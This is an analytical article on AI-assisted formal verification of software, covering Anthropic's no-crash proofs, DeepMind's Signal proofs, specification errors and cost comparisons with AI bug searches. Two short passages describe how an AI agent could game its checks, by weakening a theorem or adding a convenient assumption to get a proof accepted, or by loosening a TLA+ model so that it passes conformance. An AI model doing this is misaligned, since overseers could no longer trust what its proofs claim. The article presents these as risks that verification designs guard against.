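According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing selected materials, including the proofs for targets that needed no code changes. These proofs are the most valuable to users today because they cover source code already in use. Anthropic may be holding back other proofs until patches are available, since the repaired code could reveal the flaws.

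Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of targets that it couldn't prove. A target may be on that list because it has a bug that Claude never found, or because it is safe but the proof was too hard. We can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many targets Claude attempted. The 239 could be almost all of the attempts or a small, easy fraction, and the two cases would lead to very different predictions about the next thousand.

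### Proofs of correct behaviour

Two smaller results in the same project went beyond ruling out crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression method, follows the public standard for the format. Such a proof can also rule out wrong output, because the standard defines what the data should look like.

Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the programming language Python, and used the verification tool Verus to prove that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof can't establish that the description is right, so Anthropic also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on the new interpreter and on CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET describes all of the around 850 differences as known edge cases.

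These results are encouraging because they show that the method isn't limited to a single generic property. But both programs could be compared with a reference, a written standard in one case and a standard interpreter in the other, and most programs have neither.

### What Signal's encryption has to do

DeepMind chose to verify message secrecy in Signal's protocol, a harder property than the absence of crashes. The protocol is supposed to keep messages secret even when an attacker controls the network between two phones, and sometimes even after an attacker has stolen a key.

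A conversation starts with a handshake called PQXDH, in which the two phones agree on a shared secret. After that, a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet keeps replacing the keys. The basic idea is to put the current key kᵢ through a function F that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse:

(kᵢ₊₁, mᵢ) = F(kᵢ)

This produces the next key, kᵢ₊₁, and a key mᵢ for encrypting one message. A thief who steals k₅ can compute m₅ and the message keys after it, but can't run F backwards to get m₄. Earlier messages therefore stay secret, a property called forward secrecy.

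The thief could still follow the rest of the conversation, so the phones regularly mix in a fresh secret s:

k′ = F(k, s)

A thief who has k but not s can't compute k′ and so loses access. This recovery is called post-compromise security. The Triple Ratchet takes some of its fresh secrets from a method designed to resist quantum computers.

Even if the mathematics above is correct, a coding mistake, such as accidentally reusing an old key, could let outsiders read messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore proved the security properties of compiled code that uses an unmodified copy of libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol. They describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

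Chlipala's argument applies here too. An attacker who could take over the program by sending a malformed message could make it reveal its keys. If the theorem covers attackers who can send any message, as protocol theorems usually do, it should rule out that attack as well as mistakes in the cryptographic logic.

### How DeepMind's agents divide the work

The system, AlphaProof Code, has four main parts:

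1. An agent writes specifications in Lean under the guidance of human experts, who decide what the system should prove.
2. A formal description of 64-bit ARM machine code gives the exact effect of each instruction.
3. A team of prover agents, working without human guidance, searches for proofs that the program meets the specification.
4. A gatekeeping stage controls which proofs the system accepts. Lean's kernel must check each one against the approved specification.

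Expert approval of the specification is essential because a stuck prover agent could otherwise weaken the theorem or add a convenient assumption, and Lean would accept the result. Separating approval from proving protects against this as long as the prover agents can't edit the approved text, but it doesn't help if the experts approved a bad specification.

DeepMind says the work took four weeks and that such tasks used to take expert teams years. Chaudhuri and colleagues started from a well-studied protocol whose security goals cryptographers had already worked out, and Signal's staff advised them on their method.

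EconoTimes reports that the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review. If "codebase" means the Lean code, that is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that the proofs assume to be correct.

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the proof's length as "over three million lines", while the technical paper from the same day gives about 6.5 million. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but the difference has little effect on what DeepMind proved, because the strength of the result depends on the theorem and its assumptions.

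### Two ways to model an attacker

DeepMind's team produced two kinds of proof about Signal. They make different assumptions about cryptography, so the protection they establish differs as well.

A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so an attacker can decrypt a message only with the key and otherwise learns nothing from it. This assumption rules out guessing part of the key or finding a weakness in the cipher. It makes the reasoning much simpler, and symbolic proofs are a good way to find mistakes in how a protocol combines its parts.

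A computational proof is more realistic. It treats messages as strings of bits and lets the attacker run any practical computation on them. A typical theorem of this kind has the form

P(attacker breaks the protocol) ≤ P(breaks the cipher) + P(breaks the key exchange) + …

with one term for each cryptographic building block. If every term on the right is negligible, so is the attacker's chance of success. The proof doesn't show that the terms are negligible. Cryptographers believe that they are because many people have tried to break the building blocks and failed.

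According to EconoTimes, the computational proofs cover the secrecy and authenticity of messages, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers without a quantum computer. The result about a future quantum attacker is symbolic and covers only the secrecy of the handshake.

Quantum attackers are a practical concern because someone can record encrypted messages today and wait for a machine that can decrypt them. The symbolic proof gives good evidence that the handshake uses its quantum-resistant parts correctly, but no evidence that those parts are hard to break. If somebody found a weakness in one of Signal's building blocks similar to the one Claude exploited in HAWK, DeepMind's theorems would still be true, but one of their assumptions would be false.

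### From the test program to the app

Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, cautions that the result doesn't mean Signal has zero bugs. The proofs are about a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. A phone runs a separately compiled copy of the library inside a much larger app, so the proofs don't directly cover the instructions on the phone, even if the library's source code is the same.

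The proofs also leave out key generation, a serious omission because all the guarantees assume that an attacker can't predict the secret keys. If a phone chose its keys from a list of a thousand, an attacker could try them all, and the theorem would still be true. Such failures happen in practice. In October 2026, OpenNET also reported that an error in how the certificate authority eMudhra generated keys had made it possible to obtain certificates for any website. Browsers rely on certificates to tell a real website from an impostor.

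Key generation is a small part of the code, so it would be sensible to verify it next. But while a proof can show that a program uses random numbers correctly, measurements are needed to support the claim that a chip produces unpredictable ones.

### Why x86 matters

Few users of Anthropic's 123 libraries run them on RISC-V. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem's acknowledgement that most people use x86 or ARM processors and link the libraries dynamically to glibc, the usual standard library on Linux. A dynamically linked program loads shared libraries when it starts, so part of the code it runs depends on what else is on the computer. The RISC-V programs instead contained musl, a simpler standard library.

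The bugs Claude found are mostly relevant to every processor, because a mistake in C source code usually affects them all. The proofs are harder to transfer because they are about the RISC-V binary. For example, C lets the compiler decide whether a plain character can be negative. On Linux, a character with the value 200 normally stays 200 on RISC-V but becomes −56 on x86. A program that uses the character as a position in a 256-place table could therefore be correctly proved safe on RISC-V and still read memory before the start of the table on x86.

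In mid-September 2026, Zellic and V12 started building a framework for proofs about x86 programs. x86 has a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V, and glibc adds to the difficulty. glibc on x86 tends to run about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V before a plain C program reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins.

Leip illustrates this with `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, four of them jumps. The glibc version for the team's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it to compare many characters at once. A jump that depends on the data can divide the proof into more cases. Even a program that never calls `strcmp` itself needs the proof, since glibc calls it during start-up.

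The framework's main result so far is a proof about one complete program. The proof covers the program's execution from when Linux loads it, through glibc's start-up, memory allocation, input and output, to its exit. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem still limits what it can do before then, such as what it may print.

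The list of assumptions is fairly long. The processor must match the one in the team's virtual machine, partly because glibc chooses different versions of its functions for different processors. Linux must not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The program must be single-threaded and statically linked, and must load at a fixed address. Many Linux programs load at an unpredictable address to protect against attacks.

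So the x86 proof doesn't yet cover the way most people run software, and it covers only one program, far short of 239. I think it is mainly valuable because it shows that glibc's optimised code isn't too complicated for a complete proof. Much of the work on the processor model and glibc should also be reusable, and Leip expects such one-time costs to be spread over many later proofs. Zellic hasn't yet shown how much cheaper the second or the hundredth program will be.

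### What the proofs exclude and what they leave possible

| Project | What the proofs exclude | What they leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | Any input under 64 MB that makes one of the 239 programs crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion | Wrong output, larger inputs, flaws in functions the fuzz targets don't call, problems with threads or dynamic linking |
| Google DeepMind, computational proofs | Attacks without a quantum computer that defeat the proved protections for one-to-one messages, unless they break the underlying cryptography | Predictable keys, side channels, flaws in group chats or the phone apps, attacks with a quantum computer |
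| Google DeepMind, symbolic quantum proof | Learning the handshake's secret through a flaw in how the program uses idealised cryptography | A weakness in the quantum-resistant cryptography itself, quantum attacks on later messages |
| Zellic and V12 | Any run that reaches `main` but doesn't end as specified, under the stated assumptions | A crash during start-up, different behaviour on another processor, interference from outside the program |

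All of these results also depend on a correct description of the processor, and the xv6 project showed that such descriptions can be wrong. While AI agents were proving xv6 correct, the team found 11 bugs in the operating system, some of which could crash it. They also found a bug in the Sail model of RISC-V, a formal description of how the processor behaves, and another in the tool that translates Sail models into Lean. A proof that relied on the faulty part of the model would have been about a processor that behaves differently from a real RISC-V processor.

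The processor model deserves at least as much scrutiny as the specification. Researchers can check it by running the same instructions on the model and on real chips and comparing the results. The proofs are still worth taking seriously, because many projects can share and test one model, and a correction helps them all.

The xv6 proof also removes two of the limits in the table. First, it covers the operating system itself instead of assuming that a simplified version behaves correctly, and its main theorem also covers a small application running on it. Second, it allows several processor cores to share memory, although it assumes that they reorder their reads and writes less than the RISC-V standard permits.

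This took 1.6 million lines of proof, or about 183 for each machine instruction, which is more than five times the rate for Anthropic's single-threaded programs. Replacing the simplified Linux in Anthropic's theorems with a proof of the real one would be a much larger job, because Linux has about 6,000 times as much code as xv6.

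## Do specifications limit how fast verification can go?

Claude's no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz targets needed very little new specification because the same rule covered them all. DeepMind's proofs about Signal depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, and human experts had to decide what the system should prove. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the remaining work goes into choosing what to prove and stating it correctly.

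Suppose a project spends 5% of its effort on the specification and 95% on the proof. If AI cuts the cost of the proof by a factor of k and changes nothing else, the cost of the whole project falls by a factor of

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/k).

The project's total work falls by a factor of about 7 when k is 10 and about 17 when k is 100. Even if the proofs took no work, the total would fall only by a factor of 20, and any further reduction would have to come from the specification.

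Tolmach and Klaus, writing for a verification company, give the example of a queue shared by several threads. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether to prove memory safety or that items leave in the order they arrived, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations happen in a single step. Different answers give different theorems, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof of any of them.

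### Three ways a valid proof can mislead

A proof can be about a model that doesn't match the code. If an AI translates a TypeScript program into Lean, the translation is only the AI's interpretation of the program. The translation might leave out what happens when a file fails to open, and Lean would still accept the proofs. The autumn's proofs about machine code largely avoid this problem because they start from the instructions that run, although they still need a correct model of the processor.

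A specification can also fail to match what people wanted. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a verifier will accept the empty specification `ensures true`, which allows any result. Most mistakes are subtler. For example, if a function should find the first occurrence of a number in a sorted list, a specification that only requires the number to be at the returned position would also allow a later one.

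Finally, a theorem can hold only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Here is the message-copying routine again, this time in Dafny:

```
method Store(msg: array<char>, buf: array<char>)
  requires buf.Length == 20
  requires msg.Length >= 24
  requires msg.Length <= buf.Length
  modifies buf
{
  var i := 0;
  while i <= msg.Length
  {
    buf[i] := msg[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` lines assume that the buffer has 20 places, that every message has at least 24 characters (perhaps because of a long header), and that every message fits in the buffer. Each assumption might look reasonable alone, but no message satisfies all three. A statement of the form ∀x (P(x) ⟹ Q(x)) is true whenever no x satisfies P, so Dafny can prove that every write stays inside the buffer, even though the loop would run past the end of both arrays.

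Anyone verifying a program that calls `Store` would notice the mistake, because no caller could meet the assumptions. The mistake is more dangerous in a program's outermost function, which no verified code calls. A simple safeguard is to ask for one example input that satisfies every assumption.

### Formalizers that repair mistakes

AI systems sometimes produce impossible assumptions when they translate English into formal statements. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave one system the deliberately wrong claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system's Lean translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

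The benchmark has 12,784 pairs of steps from mathematical solutions. One step in each pair is correct, and an AI model has altered the other to make it wrong. Eight AI systems translated the steps into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover can prove the translation of a wrong step, the translator has silently corrected the mistake.

All four systems trained specifically for translation often corrected errors in the steps they were translating. Goedel, which was best at translating correct steps, also corrected the most errors. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to produce statements that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected errors much less often. They are also far larger, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

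Impossible assumptions seem to be rare in specifications for code. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written specifications that the Rust verifier Verus had accepted along with the code. About 0.1% had impossible assumptions and about 1.4% had empty guarantees. A verifier can search for both automatically, so this is probably the easiest of the three failures to control.

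### Models of the textbook instead of the system

The best evidence about models that don't match the code comes from TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of possible states and the steps between them. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, gave AI models the source code of eleven real or realistic systems, ranging from a simple lock to databases spread over several machines. They scored each TLA+ description in four ways:

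1. Is the syntax valid?
2. Can a model checker, a program that explores the possible states, run it?
3. Does it allow the steps that the researchers recorded while the real system was running?
4. Does it preserve properties the system should have, such as never letting two threads hold the same lock?

In later results from the same research group, reported in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, the leading AI models averaged close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the real system and 41% on its required properties.

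The AI models often described a textbook version of the system. When the researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a distributed database, it essentially reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, the protocol etcd uses. Claude also modelled how ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers, elects a leader. A real ZooKeeper server replaces a peer's old vote when a new one arrives, but Claude's model kept both, so it could count votes that the real server would have discarded.

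These scores are for AI models that write a description without checking it much against the running system. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks its TLA+ description against the running program. The agent adds logging to the program and repairs the description until it allows every recorded step. An agent could cheat by loosening the description, for example by letting a server vote for anyone, so Specula also checks that the description still satisfies the protocol's basic rules.

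With Claude Opus 4.8, Specula scored 100% on all four measures for five large systems. Claude Code with the same model scored 70% on conformance and 84% on required properties. Specula's developers also designed the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. Specula is cheap enough for other people to try. Across 48 systems, a complete run cost $19 to $168 and took 1.4 to 9.9 hours, whereas the developers' earlier handwritten specifications had taken months.

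Checking a model against recordings of the program is still weaker than a proof. In one test of a lock, the recordings never included one of its operations, so they couldn't show whether the model described that operation correctly. An imperfect model can still help find bugs, because someone can try to reproduce each suspected bug in the real program. Specula found 249 bugs this way, 207 of them new. Claiming that a program has no bugs requires much stronger evidence that the model matches the code.

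### Does the formal statement mean what the person meant?

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. The agent could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also had the right meaning according to two AI judges. Tolmach and Klaus quote the same study's results as 89.5% and 60.5%, apparently from an earlier version.

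Three people then reviewed all 67 statements that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected. By majority vote, they found 54 unfaithful, so at least 24% of the 227 translations were well formed but wrong. In one, a theorem about groups of matrices became false because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero.

Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed statements by 49 percentage points on average, but the share that satisfied the judges by only 27 points. An agent that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it can easily change its meaning.

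Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each made one attempt to translate every statement, without tools. Lean accepted 94% and 96% of their translations, respectively. One of the original judges accepted 83% of each model's 227 translations, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 under the same conditions. An AI review classified 4 of the 54 rejections as real translation errors and attributed most of the others to the judge.

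We don't know the newer models' true error rates, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. In an earlier comparison with human reviewers, the review process missed about one error in six. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the figure of about 60% is badly out of date for textbook mathematics.

Textbook theorems are also unusually precise, while people often describe software loosely. Programming-contest problems are somewhere in between. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write specifications for 581 contest problems. The researchers turned each specification into a program that accepts or rejects particular inputs and outputs, then ran it on the contests' official tests and on inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's solutions.

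Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, and the other leading models got between 51% and 58%. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong answers and others rejected right ones. The models often wrote incorrect specifications for problems they could program correctly. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught, which is a good reason not to rely on one AI model to approve another's specifications.

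VerusEval tested mostly older models on 762 small programming tasks. Only 42.3% of the accepted specifications passed all three of its checks, which looked for empty conditions, tried test cases and compared each specification with a reference. That figure is too pessimistic, because a failed attempt to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ. About 24% had firmer evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample.

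For example, one function was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection. Its specification required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the specification would have allowed [9].

Wang and colleagues also found that the methods with the most accepted proofs didn't consistently produce better specifications. A company that measures progress by counting accepted proofs could therefore reward loose specifications. The references weren't fully reliable either, since reviewers found likely defects in 36 of the 61 they selected for closer inspection.

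### How much can generic properties cover?

Some useful properties need almost no specification for each new program. "It never misuses memory" and "it never crashes" mean much the same thing for every program, and so does "it behaves like the reference version" once someone has chosen the reference. If these properties covered most serious vulnerabilities, verification could advance far before specifications limited it.

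The usual estimate that memory-safety problems make up 70% of vulnerabilities comes from companies' counts of flaws in their own products. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it catalogued each year were memory-safety problems. In 2020, the team behind Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, found about the same share among 912 serious bugs that had reached released versions since 2015. The products in both counts were written largely in C and C++.

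The share is similar for flaws that attackers have used. Google's Project Zero, which studies previously unknown vulnerabilities, counted 58 that attackers were known to have exploited in 2021 before a patch existed, and classified 39 of them (67%) as memory corruption. This count also leans towards browsers and operating systems, where researchers look hardest for such attacks.

The figure doesn't apply to all software. On Android, the memory-safety share fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as developers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. In web applications written in such languages, the share is probably close to zero. MITRE's 2024 ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses put cross-site scripting first and SQL injection third. Those flaws let an attacker run a script in someone else's browser or send commands to a database, and a proof of memory safety doesn't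 rule out either.

By a reasonable estimate, memory-safety proofs could rule out about two-thirds of the serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs, but only a small share of those in a typical web application. The remaining third in C and C++ programs may be more than enough for an attacker. But memory flaws are among the most likely to give an attacker full control of a program, so removing them helps more than the count alone suggests.

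Proving that a program never crashes adds protection against inputs that shut down a service. It also lets developers add their own rules with little extra work. If they assert that customers can open only their own invoices, a proof that no assertion fails will cover that rule too.

No single percentage applies to proofs that a program matches a reference version. When somebody rewrites a library in Rust, such a proof rules out every new mistake in the behaviour it compares, including logic errors, but the new version keeps every mistake in the old design. The theorem must also exclude inputs that make the old version misuse memory. Otherwise, the new version would have to reproduce the memory bugs that the rewrite is meant to remove.

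### Getting specifications right with less work

Tests can check specifications as well as programs. In a language like Dafny, a test can call a function and assert the expected result. The verifier has to prove the assertion from the function's specification, without using its code. For example, if a function returns a list and its specification requires only that the list have the right length, the verifier can't prove that the result is [3], and the test fails even if the function is correct.

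*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes using such tests with Claude Opus 4.5 on 110 programs. The tests exposed weak guarantees that the verifier had accepted. Four programs still had faulty specifications, including one that did not require an array to be non-empty. With added tests that were supposed to fail, Claude produced correct specifications for all four.

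Specifications can also come from a project's code and history. Specula's agents collect rules from comments, tests and bug reports, and have to give evidence for each rule. In a textbook version of Raft, a server treats an entry as committed only when the entry is in permanent storage. The agents learned from MongoDB's revision history that its developers had deliberately allowed a weaker guarantee to make writes faster, so the agents used a weaker rule for MongoDB.

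Basing a specification on old code could also turn a bug into a requirement, because the code shows what the program does, which may not be what its developers wanted. A public standard is a safer source where one exists, as it did for SymCrypt and zlib, because it is independent of the code.

Writing one specification for a whole class of tasks also helps. In lf-lean, for example, people could check the tool that generated the equivalence theorems instead of reading every theorem. A verified compiler goes further, because a single theorem covers every program it compiles.

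Tolmach and Klaus both recommend using a fixed translator, rather than a language model, to turn code into a formal model. If a fixed translator gets one construct wrong, correcting the rule for that construct fixes every future translation. A language model may make a similar mistake again in the next program. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* proposes a single shared formal description for each major programming language. For C, it would replace the dozens of incompatible descriptions that now exist.

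Someone still has to read whatever specification remains. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to formalise about 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments. People spent one to two times as long on this as on writing the original paper, compared with about ten times as long for traditional formalisation. They spent most of that time on the definitions and theorem statements, which they revised dozens of times. The work also exposed a real error in the paper.

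Claude often got the order of "for every" and "there exists" wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) has an example from calculus, about a function f that should reach a maximum on some set K:

∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x)  and  ∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x).

The left-hand statement means that the function reaches its maximum at some point x. The right-hand one is true of any function, because we can always choose x = y. Lean accepts both as well formed, and a tired reviewer could easily mistake one for the other.

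Claude also defined attackers who remembered less than real ones would, which made the security theorem weaker than it looked. Dalal found most of these problems only after building a page that showed each Lean statement beside its English version. He recommends writing the trusted part by hand and using AI only for the proofs.

He estimates that a full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. That is manageable for a protocol that stays the same for years. But an online shop might change its pricing rules every week, and somebody would have to review the affected specifications each time, even if the new proofs took little effort to produce.

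## How do the two compare on the same software and the same budget?

Most published results measure either bug finding or proving, on different programs and with different amounts of computing. In a few experiments, researchers have tried both on the same program, and published costs allow a rough estimate of what each achieves for the same money.

### Seven planted bugs

During its work on the 123 libraries, Anthropic planted seven bugs in an interpreter written in Rust. Random testing found two of them, and an attempt to prove the interpreter correct found all seven.

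Seven bugs are a small sample. A method that catches 65% of such bugs would catch all seven about 5% of the time. The evidence that the proof attempt does better than random testing is a little stronger. The proof attempt caught five bugs that random testing missed, and random testing caught none that the proof attempt missed. If the two methods were equally good, all five differences would favour the proof attempt with a probability of 1 in 32.

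The trial also leaves out the most important competing method, which is searching for bugs with AI models that read the code. Defenders and attackers now use these models, which find many bugs that random testing doesn't.

Mistakes by real programmers make a more realistic test than bugs invented for it. Chaudhuri and colleagues injected historical bugs back into Signal's code and used AlphaProof Code to find them. However, a model's training data may already describe historical bugs.

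### Why a failed proof is also a bug report

A search for flaws either finds one or finds nothing, while a proof attempt can also produce a proof. Even a failed attempt identifies a particular condition that the prover couldn't establish, and often the software really can violate that condition.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) gives the best figures on how often this happens. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, into Lean line by line, test each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove properties of it. A second agent had to approve each function. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the work had produced 418 bug reports.

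That is about one report for every ten functions. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55, or one for every 74 functions, are more serious because a normal Python program can trigger them and crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Andrews and Zhang explain that bugs go unnoticed in odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for it. A tester has to think of that case, whereas a proof can't be finished without dealing with it. The proofs are about the Lean copies, so they give weaker assurance about CPython itself than a proof about its machine code would.

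It's less clear whether attempting a proof finds more bugs than having the same model review the code. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to write Rocq proofs about the same blockchain software. Anthropic's December comparison of methods for finding logic bugs suggests a smaller difference. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best two of the four methods were having the model read the code for flaws and having it try to argue informally that the program was correct.

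Using the informal method, Claude tried to prove that safe Rust code can't misuse memory and found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after it has been freed, because of a bug that had been in the Rust compiler for more than seven years. An informal argument takes much less work than a formal proof, and a failed attempt can reveal bugs like this one. But a successful argument doesn't give the defender a guarantee, because no proof checker has confirmed it.

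### A proved program and its unproved rival

*Keel* (2026) compares two programs that check certificates inside the Linux kernel. Certificates are machine-readable arguments that a small program is safe for the kernel to run. The Keel checker has a proof of soundness, while the one from a system called BCF doesn't.

The researchers fuzzed both programs side by side with about 64 million altered certificates over four 30-minute sessions. Keel never crashed, hung, leaked memory or set off a sanitizer. The unproved checker failed in several ways. For example, some inputs set off internal warnings, which stop the whole machine if its kernel is configured to halt on a warning.

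By itself, finding no failures in 64 million tests would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 21 million certificates of this kind make Keel fail. The theorem already covers every certificate, so the fuzzing was mainly useful for testing the trusted base, such as whether the compiled C behaves as the proof assumes.

This is the comparison that matters most to a user choosing between two programs, and the proved program clearly won. But the same people designed both Keel and the test. Keel was also written to be proved, while most software owners have to decide what to do with code they already run.

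### What does one proof cost?

Each verified fuzz target in Anthropic's project reportedly took more than 100 million tokens. The dollar cost depends on how many of those tokens the model wrote and how many it read. The table uses the list prices of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, as a guide.

| Kind of token | Price per million | Cost of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | $25 | $2,500 |
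| Read for the first time | $5 | $500 |
| Read again from a cache | $0.50 | $50 |

An agent that works on one proof for days rereads the same files many times, so the true cost could be well below $2,500. It could also be higher, because 100 million is a minimum and the newest models may cost more per token.

Another very large proof gives a rough check. Anthropic reports that Claude used about six billion output tokens to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, or about 460 tokens per line, including thinking and failed attempts. The average proof in the fuzz-target project has about 750,000 lines, which at the same rate would take 350 million output tokens and cost $8,700. This is probably too high, since the fuzz-target proofs share a lot of routine reasoning. A working figure of $2,500 seems reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by a factor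 of three or more in either direction.

At $2,500 each, the 239 targets would have cost about $600,000 in computing. Proving all of the roughly 7,000 entry points in Anthropic's exploit test would cost $17.5 million, if the rest were no harder to prove. The rest may well be harder, because Anthropic also had targets it couldn't prove.

Some proofs need a lot of human supervision, which the token count doesn't measure. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes 22 theorems about parts of a widely used compression library. The work on one function, `lzma_decode`, took 1,595 agent sessions, and people had to approve every change to the models and specifications. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that the proof of the xv6 operating system took 102 days and that agents wrote about 1.27 million of its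 lines. At 460 tokens per line, generating those lines would cost about $15,000, probably less than the salary of one engineer supervising the work for 102 days.

The number of tokens needed is also falling. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, used fewer than Claude Opus 5, released two months earlier. If each new model halved the number, the $2,500 proof would cost about $310 after three more models.

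### How many searches does one proof replace?

Exploits and proofs are different units, so counting how many of each a budget buys doesn't measure how much safer or less safe anyone is. For $2,500, an attacker could make two or three Firefox exploits at Epoch AI's cost of $1,000 each, and each would work until users installed a patch. For the same money, a defender could get one proof that rules out every crash and memory error at one entry point of one version of a library.

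Comparing a proof with a search by the same defender makes more sense. In the 2025 final of DARPA's competition, using AI systems to find and patch flaws cost about $152 per task. If a search costs $150, one proof costs as much as 17 searches.

Whether 17 searches are as good as a proof depends on how hard the remaining flaws are to find. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that all 17 miss it is 1 in 131,000, so the owner gains little by paying for a proof. If each search has only a 5% chance, the chance that all 17 miss it is 42%. For the same money, a proof would have exposed the flaw or ruled out flaws of that kind. These figures assume that the searches are independent, and repeated searches with the same model will do worse.

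The proof looks less attractive if the code keeps changing. Let C be the cost of the first proof, S the cost of one search, and r the cost of repairing the proof after each release, as a fraction of C. For n releases, proving costs C + (n − 1)rC and searching costs nS. The two are equal when

n = C(1 − r) / (S − rC).

With C = $2,500 and S = $150, the results are:

| Cost of repairing the proof for each release | Releases until the proof is no dearer than searching |
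|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 |
| $50 (2%) | 25 |
| $100 (4%) | 48 |
| $125 (5%) | 95 |
| $150 (6%) or more | Never |

Re-verifying the seL4 kernel after adding one feature took about 5% as much effort as the original proof. At that rate, verifying a program with weekly releases would take almost two years to break even. AI agents now do much of this proof repair, for example at Microsoft, but nobody has published what it costs per release.

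Searching can also become cheaper after the first time, because a defender can search only the code that changed. If that search cost $15, repairing the proof after the same change would have to cost less than $15 for the proof ever to become as cheap overall as searching.

Proof compares best with searching on software that never changes. Even then, an owner who relies on searching has to search again whenever a stronger model comes out, because attackers will have that model too. If a new model came out every two months, the owner would run 17 searches in less than three years. After that, proof would be cheaper, and it would have protected the software the whole time.

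These calculations compare only what defenders pay. A bank might be right to pay for a proof that never breaks even, because a single missed flaw could cost it millions.

### The bill after the search ends

The $150 doesn't include most of the human work that follows a search. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of raw AI findings about six open-source projects and, after checking them, sent the maintainers 99 reports. Even if "thousands" means only two thousand, fewer than one finding in twenty became a report.

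Suppose an engineer paid $100 an hour spends one hour checking the findings of each search. Each search then costs $250, and ten searches cost as much as a proof. If checking takes five hours, the number falls to four. Whether someone has to check the findings therefore matters much more than a small saving in tokens.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* responds to this problem. People had reviewed over 6,000 of the company's vulnerability reports by October 2026, and the reviews were delaying disclosure. Open-source projects can now choose to receive findings as soon as the model produces them, without human review. Maintainers, rather than Anthropic's reviewers, then check the findings, so the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with serious reports.

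Even Microsoft's engineers could not patch bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, as fast as Claude Mythos Preview found them, according to an internal presentation described in a ProPublica story republished by Techdirt. The model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in April alone.

Proofs also need human work, but at a different stage. Somebody has to read the specification, check the trusted base, and fix any bugs the proof attempt exposes. Keles points out that the reading and checking make a claimed proof harder for an outsider to judge than a claimed bug, which anyone can reproduce. For the no-crash proofs, many programs can share one specification and one trusted base, which is a large part of why these proofs are affordable.

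### How much software has a proof?

Google's OSS-Fuzz service covered about 1,000 projects in May 2025, so the 123 libraries are about 12% of that total, or less if the service has grown. That share overstates how much code the proofs cover, because the number of proved targets (239) is only about 3% of the number of entry points in Anthropic's exploit test.

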